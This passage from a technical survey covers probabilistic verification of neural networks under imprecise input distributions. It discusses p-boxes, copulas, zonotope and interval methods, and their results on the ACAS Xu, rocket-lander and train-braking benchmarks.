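The first term covers everything below and to the left of the upper-right corner. The next two remove the parts outside the rectangle, and the last adds back the part they both removed. With more inputs, the formula still has one term for each corner, which is positive if the corner uses an even number of lower endpoints and negative otherwise.

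Gray and colleagues use these volumes to turn several p-boxes and a copula into one list of weighted boxes. Slicing a p-box at evenly spaced levels divides the range of levels into intervals, so each combination of slices, one from each p-box, corresponds to a rectangle of levels. The combination's weight is the volume of that rectangle. This is sound for the same reason as slicing a single p-box. Multiplying the slice weights is the special case C = Π, which Gray and colleagues say most authors choose.

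In the worked example, one variable has five slices and another has three, so multiplying their weights would give every combination a weight of 1/15, or 0.067. The example instead uses a Gaussian copula, the copula of jointly normal variables, with a correlation of −0.8. The combination of the two lowest slices then has a weight of 0.002, and the combination of the first variable's lowest slice with the second's highest has a weight of 0.167. The focal elements are the same in both cases.

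Gray and colleagues also show how much dependence between inputs can affect a probability of failure. One of their test systems is an oscillator whose starting position and velocity are each between 0.8 and 1.2. It fails if the point (position, velocity) comes within 1.2 of the origin during a set period. The point moves on a circle around the origin, so the oscillator fails only if both starting values are low. The computed failure probability is 0 when the correlation between them is −1, and the upper bound rises as the correlation increases. At a correlation of −0.8, the two values are rarely low together, and the failure probability is at most 0.0000175.

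A correlation alone does not determine the copula. Ferson and colleagues, in their report on dependence, take two variables that are each uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 25. If the variables are independent, their sum is below 14 with probability 0.125. If they are known only to be uncorrelated, that probability can range from 0 to about 0.4. An estimated correlation near zero therefore does not justify multiplying the weights. A correlation such as −0.8 determines the weights only after the engineer has also chosen a type of copula.

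### Several meanings of independence

Independence has one meaning for a single pair of distributions but several for sets of distributions, because the unknown part of one input may be related to the unknown part of another. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, explain the differences with two urns of ten balls each. The first urn has 5 red balls, 2 white ones and 3 of unknown colour. The second has 3 red, 3 white and 4 unknown. Someone draws one ball from each urn, and the problem is to find the probability that the colours match.

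Under strong independence, each urn has a fixed but only partly known composition, and the two draws are independent. The probability of red is some p between 0.5 and 0.8 for the first urn and some q between 0.3 and 0.7 for the second. The colours match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which ranges from 0.38 to 0.62.

Random-set independence assumes less. The draws are still independent, but the balls of unknown colour are now blank, and someone paints any blank ball that was drawn after both draws, using an unknown procedure that may depend on the other ball. A match is certain only if both balls are already red or both are already white, which has probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.21. A match is impossible only if the balls already have different colours, which also has probability 0.21. The probability of a match is therefore between 0.21 and 0.79.

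| Assumption about the two draws | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Random-set independence | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Epistemic independence: seeing one colour does not change the bounds for the other | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Strong independence | 0.38 to 0.62 |

Multiplying the weights of focal elements assumes random-set independence. Under this assumption, the focal elements are chosen independently, but the values inside them may depend on each other in any way. Ferson and colleagues point out that random-set independence allows every joint distribution that strong independence allows. An engineer who is sure that the inputs are strongly independent can therefore multiply weights safely, although the bounds may be wider than necessary.

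Couso and colleagues note that the two meanings give the same bounds when an event requires x1 to lie in one set and x2 to lie in another. These bounds are the products of the separate lower and upper probabilities. For example, if x1 is uniform on [a, 2], with a between −2 and −1, and x2 is uniform on [−1, 1], the probability that x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 0.5 is between 0.0625 and 0.083 under either meaning. The bounds could differ for the event y2 = 0, which holds when x1 ≤ −|x2|, because the limit on x1 changes with x2.

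Assuming strong independence when it doesn't hold can hide a risk. Ferson and colleagues analyse a pressure tank that can rupture through failures of six components. If all the failures are independent, the probability of a rupture is about 0.000035 each time the system runs. With the same failure rates and no assumption about dependence, the probability lies between 0.00003 and 0.00014, so the risk may be up to four times the estimate that assumes independence. They recommend making no assumption about dependence by default and requiring evidence for independence.

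### The example without independence

With two slices per input, the example network has four cells, and each slice has a weight of 0.5. Let w be the weight of the cell where both inputs are high. The weights of the other cells follow, because the cells in each row and column must add up to the weight of that slice:

| | x2 in [−1, 0] | x2 in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| x1 in [−2, 0] | w | 0.5 − w |
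| x1 in [0, 2] | 0.5 − w | w |

Assuming independence fixes w at 0.25, but without that assumption w can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The zonotopes do not change, so the same cells can reach each event as before. Only the cell with both inputs high can produce y1 ≤ −2, and both cells with x1 in [0, 2] can produce y2 ≥ 2.

| Dependence | w | P(y1 ≤ −2) | P(y2 ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite levels (W) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
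| Gaussian copula, correlation −0.8 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Independent (Π) | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Equal levels (M) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Unknown | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

The bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2) do not depend on w, because the two cells that affect them make up one whole slice of x1 and their weights always add to 0.5.

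With finer slices, not knowing the dependence loosens the bounds only slightly. At ten slices per input, three cells can reach y1 ≤ −2, all in the top slice of x2. Their total weight is 0.03 if the inputs are independent and at most 0.1, the weight of that slice, if the dependence is unknown. With N slices the bound is 1/N, which approaches the exact value of 0 as N grows. The bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2) at ten slices are 0.2 and 0.3 under any dependence, whereas the plain DSI method returned [0, 1] for this event with 100 elements and unknown dependence.

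For a general event, a linear program finds the upper bound by maximizing the total weight of the cells that touch the event. The unknowns are the cell weights, and the constraints are the slice totals. Minimizing the total weight of the cells inside the event under the same constraints gives the lower bound. This calculation combines zonotopes with unknown dependence, which the published zonotope method does not cover. Goubault and colleagues list combining copulas and zonotopes as future work.

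### Coupled DSIs

Goubault and colleagues have instead added copulas to the plain DSI method. They presented the result, coupled DSIs, at an online seminar that Destercke (2026) announced for 29 January 2026. Each input has its own DSI, and the user supplies one exactly known copula for all the inputs. The method then tracks this dependence through the network, along with the dependence that the network itself creates.

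An affine step combines the focal elements of the inputs by interval arithmetic, as before, but uses copula volumes as weights. The method also keeps an index map, which lists the interval that each input cell leads to in every output of the layer. For two slices per input, the first layer of the example gives:

| Input cell | Interval for x1 − x2 | Interval for x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 low, x2 low | [−2, 1], second | [−3, 0], first |
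| x1 low, x2 high | [−3, 0], first | [−2, 1], second |
| x1 high, x2 low | [0, 3], fourth | [−1, 2], third |
| x1 high, x2 high | [−1, 2], third | [0, 3], fourth |

The ordinal numbers give each interval's position in its list, sorted from low to high. Two lists of four intervals have sixteen combinations, but only the four in the table have any weight. For example, the fourth intervals of x1 − x2 and x1 + x2, both [0, 3], can never occur together because they come from different input cells. Separate lists would have to allow that combination, and the plain method lost most of its precision by allowing such combinations.

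The method adds the weights of all input cells that lead to the same combination of output intervals. Cumulative sums of these weights give the values of a new copula at the corners of the grid, and the next layer starts from that copula. The copula is undetermined between the corners, but the method only needs its values at the corners.

A strictly increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid, changes the endpoints of each interval but not its weight or the copula. ReLU is harder because it can put an atom at 0, and Sklar's theorem then no longer gives a unique copula. If a hidden unit is 0 half the time, the joint distribution of the outputs does not determine the copula at levels between 0 and 0.5 for that unit. When the inputs have p-boxes, the size of the atom is also uncertain.

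The method avoids those levels by merging focal elements. In the precise form given by Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues, all intervals with a lower end of at most 0 become a single element, which runs from 0 to their highest upper end. Entirely positive intervals stay as they are. In the table above, all eight intervals have a lower end of 0 or less, so each hidden unit is left with the single element [0, 3].

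### Results on the example, and a reversal

Goubault and colleagues compare the methods on P(y2 ≥ 2) with independent inputs:

| Inputs | Focal elements per input | Uncoupled DSI | Coupled DSI | DSZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Uniform | 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Uniform | 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.248 to 0.252 | 0.25 to 0.251 |
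| Normal | 10 | 0 to 0.27 | 0 to 0.98 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Normal | 100 | 0 to 0.186 | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Normal | 1,000 | 0.003 to 0.182 | 0.064 to 0.093 | 0.066 to 0.067 |

For uniform inputs, coupling removes nearly all of the excess width, shrinking the interval from 0.44 to 0.004 at 1,000 elements. Since the inputs are independent in every row, the whole improvement comes from tracking the dependence between the two hidden units. The coupled method took 3.4 seconds at this size, about twice as long as either of the others.

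With ten normal elements, coupling loosens the upper bound from 0.27 to 0.98, and at 100 elements the coupled bound is still higher than the uncoupled one. Goubault and colleagues do not explain this, but they list the very conservative treatment of ReLU among the method's limitations. A hand calculation shows how merging can produce the effect.

Slicing a normal distribution at evenly spaced levels produces wide slices in the tails. With standard deviations of 2/3 and 1/3, the top slice of x1 is [0.85, 2] and the bottom slice of x2 is [−1, −0.43]. Their sum is in [−0.15, 1.57]. Because this interval starts just below 0, it joins the merged element of h2, which becomes [0, 1.57] and has a weight of 0.6. The other hidden unit has the same merged element. Two values of up to 1.57 can sum to more than 2, so every cell in which both units have the merged element counts towards the upper probability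 of y2 ≥ 2. That includes all ten cells with x1 in its lowest slice, even though neither hidden unit exceeds 0.15 there.

Applying the merging rule to all 100 cells gives an upper bound of about 0.8, while applying ReLU to each cell without merging gives 0.12. Merging therefore accounts for most of the increase. The published bound of 0.98 is higher, perhaps because the program merges differently. One possible difference is that it splits elements that cross 0, a step mentioned in the seminar slides but absent from the later paper.

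Ten uniform slices avoid the problem because they all have the same width. The merged element is [0, 0.6], so two values from it add up to at most 1.2, well below 2. Dividing the tails of a normal distribution into slices of equal width, with smaller weights, should help for the same reason.

Goubault and colleagues say the method performs on par with DSZ. The uniform rows support this at 100 elements or more, but for 1,000 normal elements the coupled interval is 0.029 wide, compared with 0.001 for DSZ. Coupling also does not remove the wrapping effect of interval arithmetic. However, the method can handle functions such as the sigmoid without merging, as in their tests on train-braking networks, and it can bound the probability that several output conditions hold at the same time.

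### When the copula itself is uncertain

Coupled DSIs require the exact copula of the inputs, which an engineer may know no better than the input distributions. An imprecise copula replaces it with the set of all copulas between a lower and an upper function. If the engineer knows nothing about how two inputs depend on each other, these functions are W and M. If, for every pair of levels, the two inputs are at least as likely to both be at or below those levels as independent inputs would be, the functions are Π and M.

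In June 2026, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues published a method for propagating imprecise copulas. An imprecise copula makes the weight of every cell uncertain, so the method uses interval belief structures (IBSs) instead of DSIs. An IBS is a list of focal elements, each with a lower and an upper limit on its weight. Some choice of weights within these limits must add up to 1, which is possible exactly when the lower limits add up to at most 1 and the upper limits add up to at least 1.

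Some of the limits may be looser than that total allows. Suppose three weights lie in [0.1, 0.6], [0.2, 0.3] and [0.3, 0.4]. The second and third add up to between 0.5 and 0.7, so the first must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Normalisation tightens each interval in this way:

- new lower limit: the larger of the old one and 1 minus the sum of the other upper limits
- new upper limit: the smaller of the old one and 1 minus the sum of the other lower limits

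The lower and upper functions of an imprecise copula only have to be quasi-copulas, not copulas. Quasi-copulas behave like copulas at the edges, never decrease, and never rise faster than their arguments, but they can give a rectangle a negative volume. W does this once there are three inputs, when W(u, v, t) = max(0, u + v + t − 2). The volume it gives to the region where all three levels are above 0.5 is 1 − 3 × 0.5 + 0 − 0 = −0.5. Probabilities can't be negative, so W can't be the copula of three inputs. Intuitively, if x1 always has the opposite level to x2 and to x3, then x2 and x3 must have the same level.

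When such functions are the limits, there may be no copula between them. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues report that the original definition of an imprecise copula allowed this. They use a later definition, which requires the limits to be as tight as possible and to have at least one copula between them.

### Bounding the weight of one cell

The method bounds a cell's weight by evaluating the volume formula twice. The lower mixed volume uses the lower function at corners with a positive sign and the upper function at corners with a negative sign. The upper mixed volume swaps the two functions. If the levels where the slices begin and end are also uncertain, the lower volume uses the smallest rectangle those levels allow, and the upper volume uses the largest.

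Take the cell of the example in which both inputs are high, with an imprecise copula between Π and M. Let the two slices of x2 have weight 0.5 each, but let the lower slice of x1 have a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The smallest rectangle of levels runs from 0.6 to 1 for x1 and from 0.5 to 1 for x2, and the largest runs from 0.4 to 1 and from 0.5 to 1. The two volumes are:

- lower: 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 + Π(0.6, 0.5) = −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2
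- upper: 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 + M(0.4, 0.5) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5

With independent inputs, the upper volume would be 0.1 + Π(0.4, 0.5) = 0.3, so the weight would lie between 0.2 and 0.3. This range comes from the uncertain slice weights, and possible positive dependence raises the upper limit to 0.5. Both limits are attainable in this cell, so none of the width is approximation error.

### From cells to output probabilities

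Affine steps and activations work much as they do for coupled DSIs, with an index map and the same merging at 0. At each corner of the output grid, the new copula has a lower and an upper value, which bound the total weight of the input cells that lead to intervals at or below that corner. The sum of these cells' lower limits is one lower bound on the total. Subtracting the upper limits of all the other cells from 1 gives another, and the method uses the larger of the two. It computes the upper value the same way, swapping the lower and upper limits and keeping the smaller result.

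These sums give sound bounds, but the bounds can be wider than necessary. Suppose all four slices in the example have weight exactly 0.5 and the copula is between Π and M. The two cells with equal levels then have weights in [0.25, 0.5], and the other two have weights in [0, 0.25]. In the table for coupled DSIs, the two cells with x1 low lead to the first two intervals of both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2. Their total weight must be 0.5, because together they form one slice of x1. The method adds their lower limits and their upper limits separately, so it bounds the total by [0.25, 0.75].

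The same loss would affect P(y2 ≥ 2). Its bounds stayed at [0, 0.5] under unknown dependence only because the weights in each slice of x1 had a fixed total. An IBS limits each weight and the overall total but leaves out the slice totals. With the copula between W and M, every cell weight is in [0, 0.5], so an IBS would allow the two cells with x1 high to have a total weight of 1. A linear program that included the slice totals would avoid this, but it would have to be solved again for each event.

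After the last layer, one more affine step computes z = Hy − w. The belief and plausibility of z ≤ 0 are the lower and upper probabilities that the output y satisfies the linear condition Hy ≤ w. For several conditions, the copula bounds their joint probability, so the method does not need the faulty DSI rule for conjunctions.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave implementation and benchmarks to future work. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. They say it grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and that the number of focal elements also grows exponentially with each affine step. A layer of 20 units with ten focal elements each has a grid of 10^20 cells. They expect to need further merging to keep the computation manageable, and the results for ten normal elements show how much precision a merge can lose.

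## Cost, refinement and results on benchmark networks

DSZ gave the tightest bounds on the example network, where the computation it required hardly mattered. With more inputs, it may need too much computation to run at all. DSZ propagates one zonotope for every combination of input slices, so the number of zonotopes is the product of the slice counts. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, Goubault and Putot used 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 slices, which makes 600,000 zonotopes. One such run took 46 seconds, or about 13,000 zonotopes a second.

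Each additional input multiplies the number of zonotopes by the number of slices in its range. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so halving each pixel's range would produce 2^784 zonotopes, a number with 237 digits. The zonotopes can be processed independently, but a thousand processors working in parallel could handle only about ten more inputs, with two slices each, in the same time as one processor. Goubault and Putot acknowledge that the method still has scalability issues and that its efficiency depends on the size of the input grid.

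Depth costs much less, because a deeper network makes each zonotope more expensive but does not add to their number.

Even with five inputs, uniform refinement soon becomes slow. Doubling all five slice counts multiplies the number of zonotopes by 32, which would lengthen a 46-second run to about 25 minutes.

### Slicing the inputs that matter

An uneven grid can greatly reduce the number of zonotopes needed for the example network. With 1,000 slices for each input, DSZ propagates a million zonotopes and bounds the probability that y2 ≥ 2 within [0.25, 0.251]. A hand calculation gives the same bounds with 1,000 slices for x1 and one for x2, which takes only 1,000 zonotopes. When x1 is at least 1, both hidden units are active for every x2 in [−1, 1], so the zonotope is exact without slicing x2. When x1 is just below 1, the relaxation error is too small to push another slice over the threshold.

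With only ten slices for x1, the shortcut raises the upper bound from 0.3 to 0.4. It also suits only this event. For y1 ≤ −2, x2 would need the fine slices instead, because y1 equals −2·x2 when both units are on.

Nobody can find such facts by inspecting the weights of a large trained network. Goubault and Putot chose the counts 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 by hand, giving more slices to inputs with wider ranges. They also wrote a simple loop that chooses the counts automatically. It starts with one slice per input, then decides where to slice more finely using a basic sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly the result responds to each input. It stops when the probability interval is narrower than a width the user sets.

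On the collision-avoidance network with the label 1-6 and a target width of 0.05, the refinement loop took 112 seconds and gave bounds of [0, 0.0276]. It ended with the five inputs divided into 5, 81, 38, 5 and 5 slices, which makes 384,750 zonotopes. The manual grid gave [0, 0.0200] in 46 seconds. The loop was slower because its time includes the earlier, coarser rounds, but it found nearly the same allocation of slices without anyone having to decide how finely to divide each input.

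Refining the grid still wastes work, because a new cut in one input runs across the whole grid. On network 1-6, an upper bound of 0.02 means that about 12,000 of the 600,000 equally weighted zonotopes touch the unsafe region. The other 98% are safe, so most of the zonotopes created by a new cut lie in regions already proved safe. The algorithms of Boetius and colleagues and of Li and colleagues avoid this waste by splitting only undecided boxes.

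The wide tail slices of a normal distribution are a drawback here too, as they were for the coupled method on the example network. If the range extends three standard deviations to each side of the mean and is cut into five slices, the two outer slices each cover 36% of it, so the relaxations are loosest there. Goubault and Putot call this first discretization step inefficient and list alternatives as future work.

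### The ACAS Xu networks and Property 2

The ACAS Xu networks approximate a large lookup table that converts sensor measurements into manoeuvre advisories. According to *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), the approximation saves memory and lookup time.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Network 1-6, for example, is for the first advisory and the sixth time value. Every network has the same five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and outputs five advisory scores.

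Property 2 applies when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the highest score would make "clear of conflict" its last choice. An output is therefore unsafe when y1, the score for "clear of conflict", is greater than each of y2, y3, y4 and y5. Li and colleagues describe an output as unsafe when y1 is the smallest score, but their probabilities agree with those of other tools only if y1 is the largest.

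Goubault and Putot tested nine networks, but property 2 applies to 36, according to *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), another version of the paper by Boetius and colleagues. The choice of networks can change the results. Boetius and colleagues compared their algorithm with a probably sound tool on all 36 and found that the networks in their main table were outliers. Their algorithm gave tighter bounds in less time on 13 of the 36.

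The property sets a lowest and a highest value for each input. The tests give each input an independent normal distribution centred on the middle of its range, with both ends three standard deviations away. The DSZ analysis clamps the tails to the ends of the range.

### DSZ against ProbStar

The comparison is with ProbStar, an earlier verifier for ReLU networks with normal inputs, which splits the input set as it passes through the network and estimates the probability of each piece. In its faster setting, ProbStar drops pieces with a probability below 0.00001 and allows for them in its upper bound. It can also keep every piece and return a single estimate. All the probabilities in the table are for an unsafe output:

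| Network | DSZ bounds | Width | Seconds | ProbStar bounds | Width | Seconds | ProbStar estimate, nothing dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 0.0200 | 0.020 | 46 | 0.000003 to 0.0528 | 0.053 | 207 | 0.00002 |
| 2-2 | 0.0042 to 0.0809 | 0.077 | 48 | 0.0195 to 0.0940 | 0.075 | 299 | 0.0354 |
| 2-9 | 0 to 0.0775 | 0.077 | 51 | 0.0003 to 0.1070 | 0.107 | 505 | 0.0010 |
| 3-1 | 0.0165 to 0.0879 | 0.071 | 44 | 0.0305 to 0.0726 | 0.042 | 203 | 0.0445 |
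| 3-6 | 0.0167 to 0.1111 | 0.094 | 52 | 0.0208 to 0.1069 | 0.086 | 452 | 0.0336 |
| 3-7 | 0.00006 to 0.1361 | 0.136 | 44 | 0.0023 to 0.0750 | 0.073 | 331 | 0.0040 |
| 4-1 | 0.00001 to 0.0535 | 0.054 | 41 | 0.0010 to 0.0716 | 0.071 | 305 | 0.0023 |
| 4-7 | 0.0129 to 0.1056 | 0.093 | 44 | 0.0208 to 0.1081 | 0.087 | 419 | 0.0410 |
| 5-3 | 0 to 0.0394 | 0.039 | 40 | 0.000000002 to 0.0326 | 0.033 | 140 | 0.000000002 |

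DSZ is 3.5 to 10 times faster than ProbStar, but its interval is narrower on only three of the nine networks (1-6, 2-9 and 4-1). The average widths are close, at 0.074 for DSZ and 0.070 for ProbStar.

The times come from different computers. Goubault and Putot ran DSZ on one core but took ProbStar's times from the ProbStar paper, which used a slightly stronger machine and up to eight cores. When they repeated some ProbStar runs on their own machine, the runs on four or eight cores took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as the published times, and those on one core took 7 to 10 times as long. On network 1-6, ProbStar needed 425 seconds with eight cores and 1,489 seconds with one. DSZ's lead would therefore be larger on equal hardware than it is in the table.

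ProbStar's propagation is exact when it drops nothing, but it estimates the probability of each piece numerically, without a proven limit on the error. The DSZ bounds involve no such estimate. On network 1-6, the repeated ProbStar runs gave 0.000016, 0.0000068 and 0.0000072, depending on the number of cores, against 0.000019 in the published results.

Li and colleagues have since obtained narrower intervals than DSZ on all nine networks, with widths from 0.015 to 0.076. Their runs took between 47 and 386 seconds on a graphics processor, about as long as DSZ on network 1-6 and at least twice as long on the others. They chose the settings for their algorithm by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, so its result on that network may overstate how well it performs in general. Plain branch and bound, which always cuts a box across its longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of the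 nine.

### Probability outside the box

DSZ and ProbStar seem to disagree on two other properties, 3 and 4. The inequalities of both properties hold when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which makes it the network's advisory. Goubault and Putot tested Property 3 on network 1-7 and Property 4 on network 1-9, with 3,000 zonotopes each. DSZ returned a probability of exactly 1 in about a quarter of a second, while ProbStar returned values of about 0.98.

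An ordinary set-based verifier can prove that the inequalities hold on the whole input range, so the correct probability is 1 for any distribution that stays within the range. The difference comes from the tails of the normal distribution. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines the probability of a ProbStar as the probability that a normal vector satisfies the set's constraints. Inputs outside the range fail those constraints and add nothing to the probability, even if the network would give the same advisory there.

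A normal variable lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. Five independent normal inputs all do so with probability 0.9973^5, or 0.9866, which leaves 0.0134 outside the box formed by those ranges. DSZ keeps that probability by moving it onto the edges of the box.

The missing 0.0134 also appears in the results for Property 2. Li and colleagues reran ProbStar on normal inputs without truncating the tails, treating anything outside the box as possibly unsafe. Their upper bound for network 1-6 is 0.0663, compared with 0.0528 in the table above. The difference is 0.0134, up to rounding, on all nine networks.

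Tail probability does not explain all of ProbStar's figures. For Property 3, ProbStar gives 0.9801 to 0.9804 in the faster setting and 0.9769 when it drops nothing. For Property 4, it gives 0.9796 to 0.98 and 0.9892, respectively. For each property, the interval excludes the supposedly exact value, so at least one of the two is wrong. The 0.9892 agrees with 0.9973^4, as it should if Property 4 fixes one of the five inputs. The other figures are too low by 0.006 to 0.01, probably because of the numerical estimation.

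For Property 2, the DSZ and ProbStar columns therefore bound slightly different quantities. DSZ counts clamped inputs that land on an unsafe part of the edge, and ProbStar leaves them out. The two quantities differ by at most 0.0134, which is smaller than any width in the table but much larger than several of the estimates.

### The rocket lander

The second benchmark is a network that controls the landing of a rocket's first stage on a platform at sea. It has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. Its three outputs are the thrust of the main engine, the angle φ of that engine, and the thrust F of the side thrusters. Property 1 applies when the rocket leans between 6 and 20 degrees to one side and is turning further that way. It also fixes the direction of the previous controls. The network must then output φ < 0 or F < 0 to stop the rocket from tipping over, so an output is unsafe if φ ≥ 0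 and F ≥ 0. Property 2 is the mirror image of Property 1.

Goubault and Putot state that the networks have nine inputs but list eleven slice counts: 7, 12, 10, 17, 9, 7, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Li and colleagues also count nine inputs: two position coordinates, two velocity components, the rocket's angle, its rate of turn, and the three previous control values. The last two slice counts may be superfluous. Both are 1, so the number of zonotopes is 1,799,280 with or without them.

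| Property | Network | DSZ bounds | Seconds | ProbStar bounds | Seconds | ProbStar estimate, nothing dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.0339 | 78 | 0.000000004 to 0.0675 | 1,159 | 0.00000008 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.0135 | 84 | 0 to 0.1053 | 2,216 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.0199 | 81 | 0 to 0.0536 | 1,230 | 0.00000009 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 0.0006 | 69 | 0 to 0.0162 | 449 | 0 |

DSZ does better here than on the aircraft networks. All four of its intervals are narrower, by factors of 2 to 29, and its runs are 6 to 26 times faster, though the runtimes again come from different computers. The network has more inputs, but the grid stays manageable because the three previous control values get almost no slices. Propagating each zonotope also takes less computation because this network has 100 hidden units, compared with 300 in an aircraft network.

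Li and colleagues report much wider intervals for these networks, from 0.079 to 0.65, in 13 to 34 seconds. They stopped refining regions with a probability below 0.001, which is 100 times the threshold used in the ProbStar column above. With that higher threshold, ProbStar's interval for Property 1 on network 0 grew from 0.067 to 0.715. Comparing two tools on this benchmark is therefore not very informative unless both use the same threshold.

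### What these tests measure

Every input in the aircraft and rocket tests followed a single, fully specified normal distribution, so the true failure probability is one number and the whole width of each interval is approximation error. The tests do not show how much the bounds would widen if an engineer knew the means or spreads only within limits, the situation p-boxes are meant for.

In the example network, input imprecision alone left a gap of 0.042 when the standard deviation of x1 was known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.66. On the aircraft networks, approximation error alone averages 0.074, so it could easily hide an effect of this size.

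The DSZ bounds cover more distributions than the tests required, because focal elements do not specify how each input is distributed within a slice. In the rocket test, two of the previous control values have a single slice that spans the whole range, so the bounds hold for every distribution of those values on their ranges, even if the values depend on the other inputs. If an engineer knew nothing about these two values beyond their ranges, part of the same interval's width would come from input imprecision.

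The approximation error is far too large to verify requirements on rare failures. If a requirement allows one failure in a million, the lowest upper bound in the aircraft table, 0.02, is 20,000 times too high to prove that a network meets it. Network 5-3 may well meet this requirement, since ProbStar estimates its failure probability at about two in a billion, but its proven upper bound is 0.039.

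Finer slicing cannot realistically close this gap. If each doubling of all five slice counts halved the upper bound, lowering it from 0.02 to roughly one in a million would take about 14 doublings. Those doublings would multiply the number of zonotopes by 2^70, or about 10^21. The grid in the tests could not give a nonzero bound that small, because each of its 600,000 equally weighted zonotopes has a probability of 0.0000017.

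Lower bounds are more useful for a requirement such as a limit of one in a million. On six of the nine aircraft networks, DSZ proves that the probability of an unsafe output is at least 0.00001. Those six networks therefore fail the limit under the test's clamped inputs, however loose the upper bounds are.

### Braking trains

One published test varies the information given to the verifier about the inputs. Goubault and colleagues applied coupled DSIs, the interval method that carries a copula through the network, to eight networks that imitate the braking behaviour of the European Train Control System (ETCS). The networks have between one and eight layers and were trained on the same data. They use sigmoid activations, so the method does not need the merging step that loosens its bounds for ReLU.

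Each network has three inputs: the positions x1 and x2 of two trains, one of which stands still, and the speed v of the moving train. It has one score for braking and one for not braking, and it advises braking when the first is at least as high as the second. The question is how probable that advice is in four scenarios:

| Scenario | x1 | x2 | v | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no constraints | 0 to 50,000 | 0 to 50,000 | 0 to 150 | Depends on the inputs |
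| B: trains in a fixed order | 0 to 50,000 | 0 to 50,000, below x1 | 0 to 150 | Depends on the inputs |
| C: trains far apart | 15,000 | 35,000 | 25 to 150 | Never brake |
| D: trains too close | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 | 25 to 150 | Always brake |

The inputs in Scenario B cannot be independent, because if x1 is 1,000, then x2 must be below 1,000. The verifier must account for this when it weights its boxes, since multiplying the weights of slices would assign probability to positions that the scenario rules out.

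Goubault and colleagues modelled the scenarios first with exactly specified uniform distributions and then with imprecise normal ones. Two figures plot the braking probability for the networks, one under the uniform inputs and the other under the imprecise inputs. A third shows how the two outputs of the eight-layer network depend on each other in each scenario under the uniform inputs.

Scenarios C and D are more useful for checking the method than for showing the effect of imprecise inputs. If a network gives the correct advice everywhere in the range, the exact braking probability is 0 in scenario C and 1 in scenario D, under every distribution on that range. Any gap between the bounds is then approximation error. If a network is wrong for some speeds, the gap may also come from the input distribution, and a plot of the probability alone does not separate the two causes. Scenarios A and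 B test imprecision better because the correct advice changes within the range, so how often each piece of advice is correct depends on the distribution of positions and speeds.

Goubault and colleagues say that the wrapping effect of interval arithmetic gets worse with depth, and networks with one to eight layers test this weakness. Networks that learned the same task from the same data should give similar advice, so bounds that widen steadily with depth would suggest that the method, rather than the networks, is the cause. Goubault and colleagues also describe the coupled method as needing more computation than propagating zonotopes. These networks have three inputs, which makes them smaller problems than the aircraft and rocket benchmarks.

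### Sampling from a p-box

Chwiałkowski and colleagues propagate samples instead of sets. They study how to sample from p-boxes without losing information, and then run the samples through a ReLU network. They prove that samples from a dense enough covering of the input p-boxes, once propagated, represent the output uncertainty accurately, and they bound the error. They also show how to construct coverings for arbitrary p-boxes.

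A covering, unlike a set of random draws, guarantees that every point of a region lies within a chosen distance of one of a finite set of points. This can support a definite statement about the region. In the example network, if neither input changes by more than some amount, y2 changes by at most twice that amount. A grid with a spacing of 0.02 has a point within 0.01 of every input in each coordinate, so every y2 lies within 0.02 of the value at some grid point. If y2 is 1.97 at a grid point, it stays below 2 throughout the surrounding cell.

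About 20,000 points are enough for this grid, and the conclusion is certain, unlike one from random draws. But a grid of points grows with the number of inputs just as a grid of zonotopes does, and with a p-box, the analysis must also cover many distributions instead of one.

Chwiałkowski and colleagues report that their approach works in practice as a standalone verifier on the ACAS Xu networks. They also use it to partly assess how conservative the set-based method is. Any distribution in a p-box can help with this check, because its failure probability cannot exceed the true upper probability. If a verifier reports an upper bound of 0.08 and some distribution in the box has a failure probability of 0.05, the bound exceeds the true upper probability by at most 0.03.

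## What the bounds add to verification under one distribution

The aircraft and rocket tests gave each input a single normal distribution, and several verifiers accept only one distribution at a time. What p-boxes can add to these verifiers depends on where each one uses the input distribution.

### Verifiers that split the inputs

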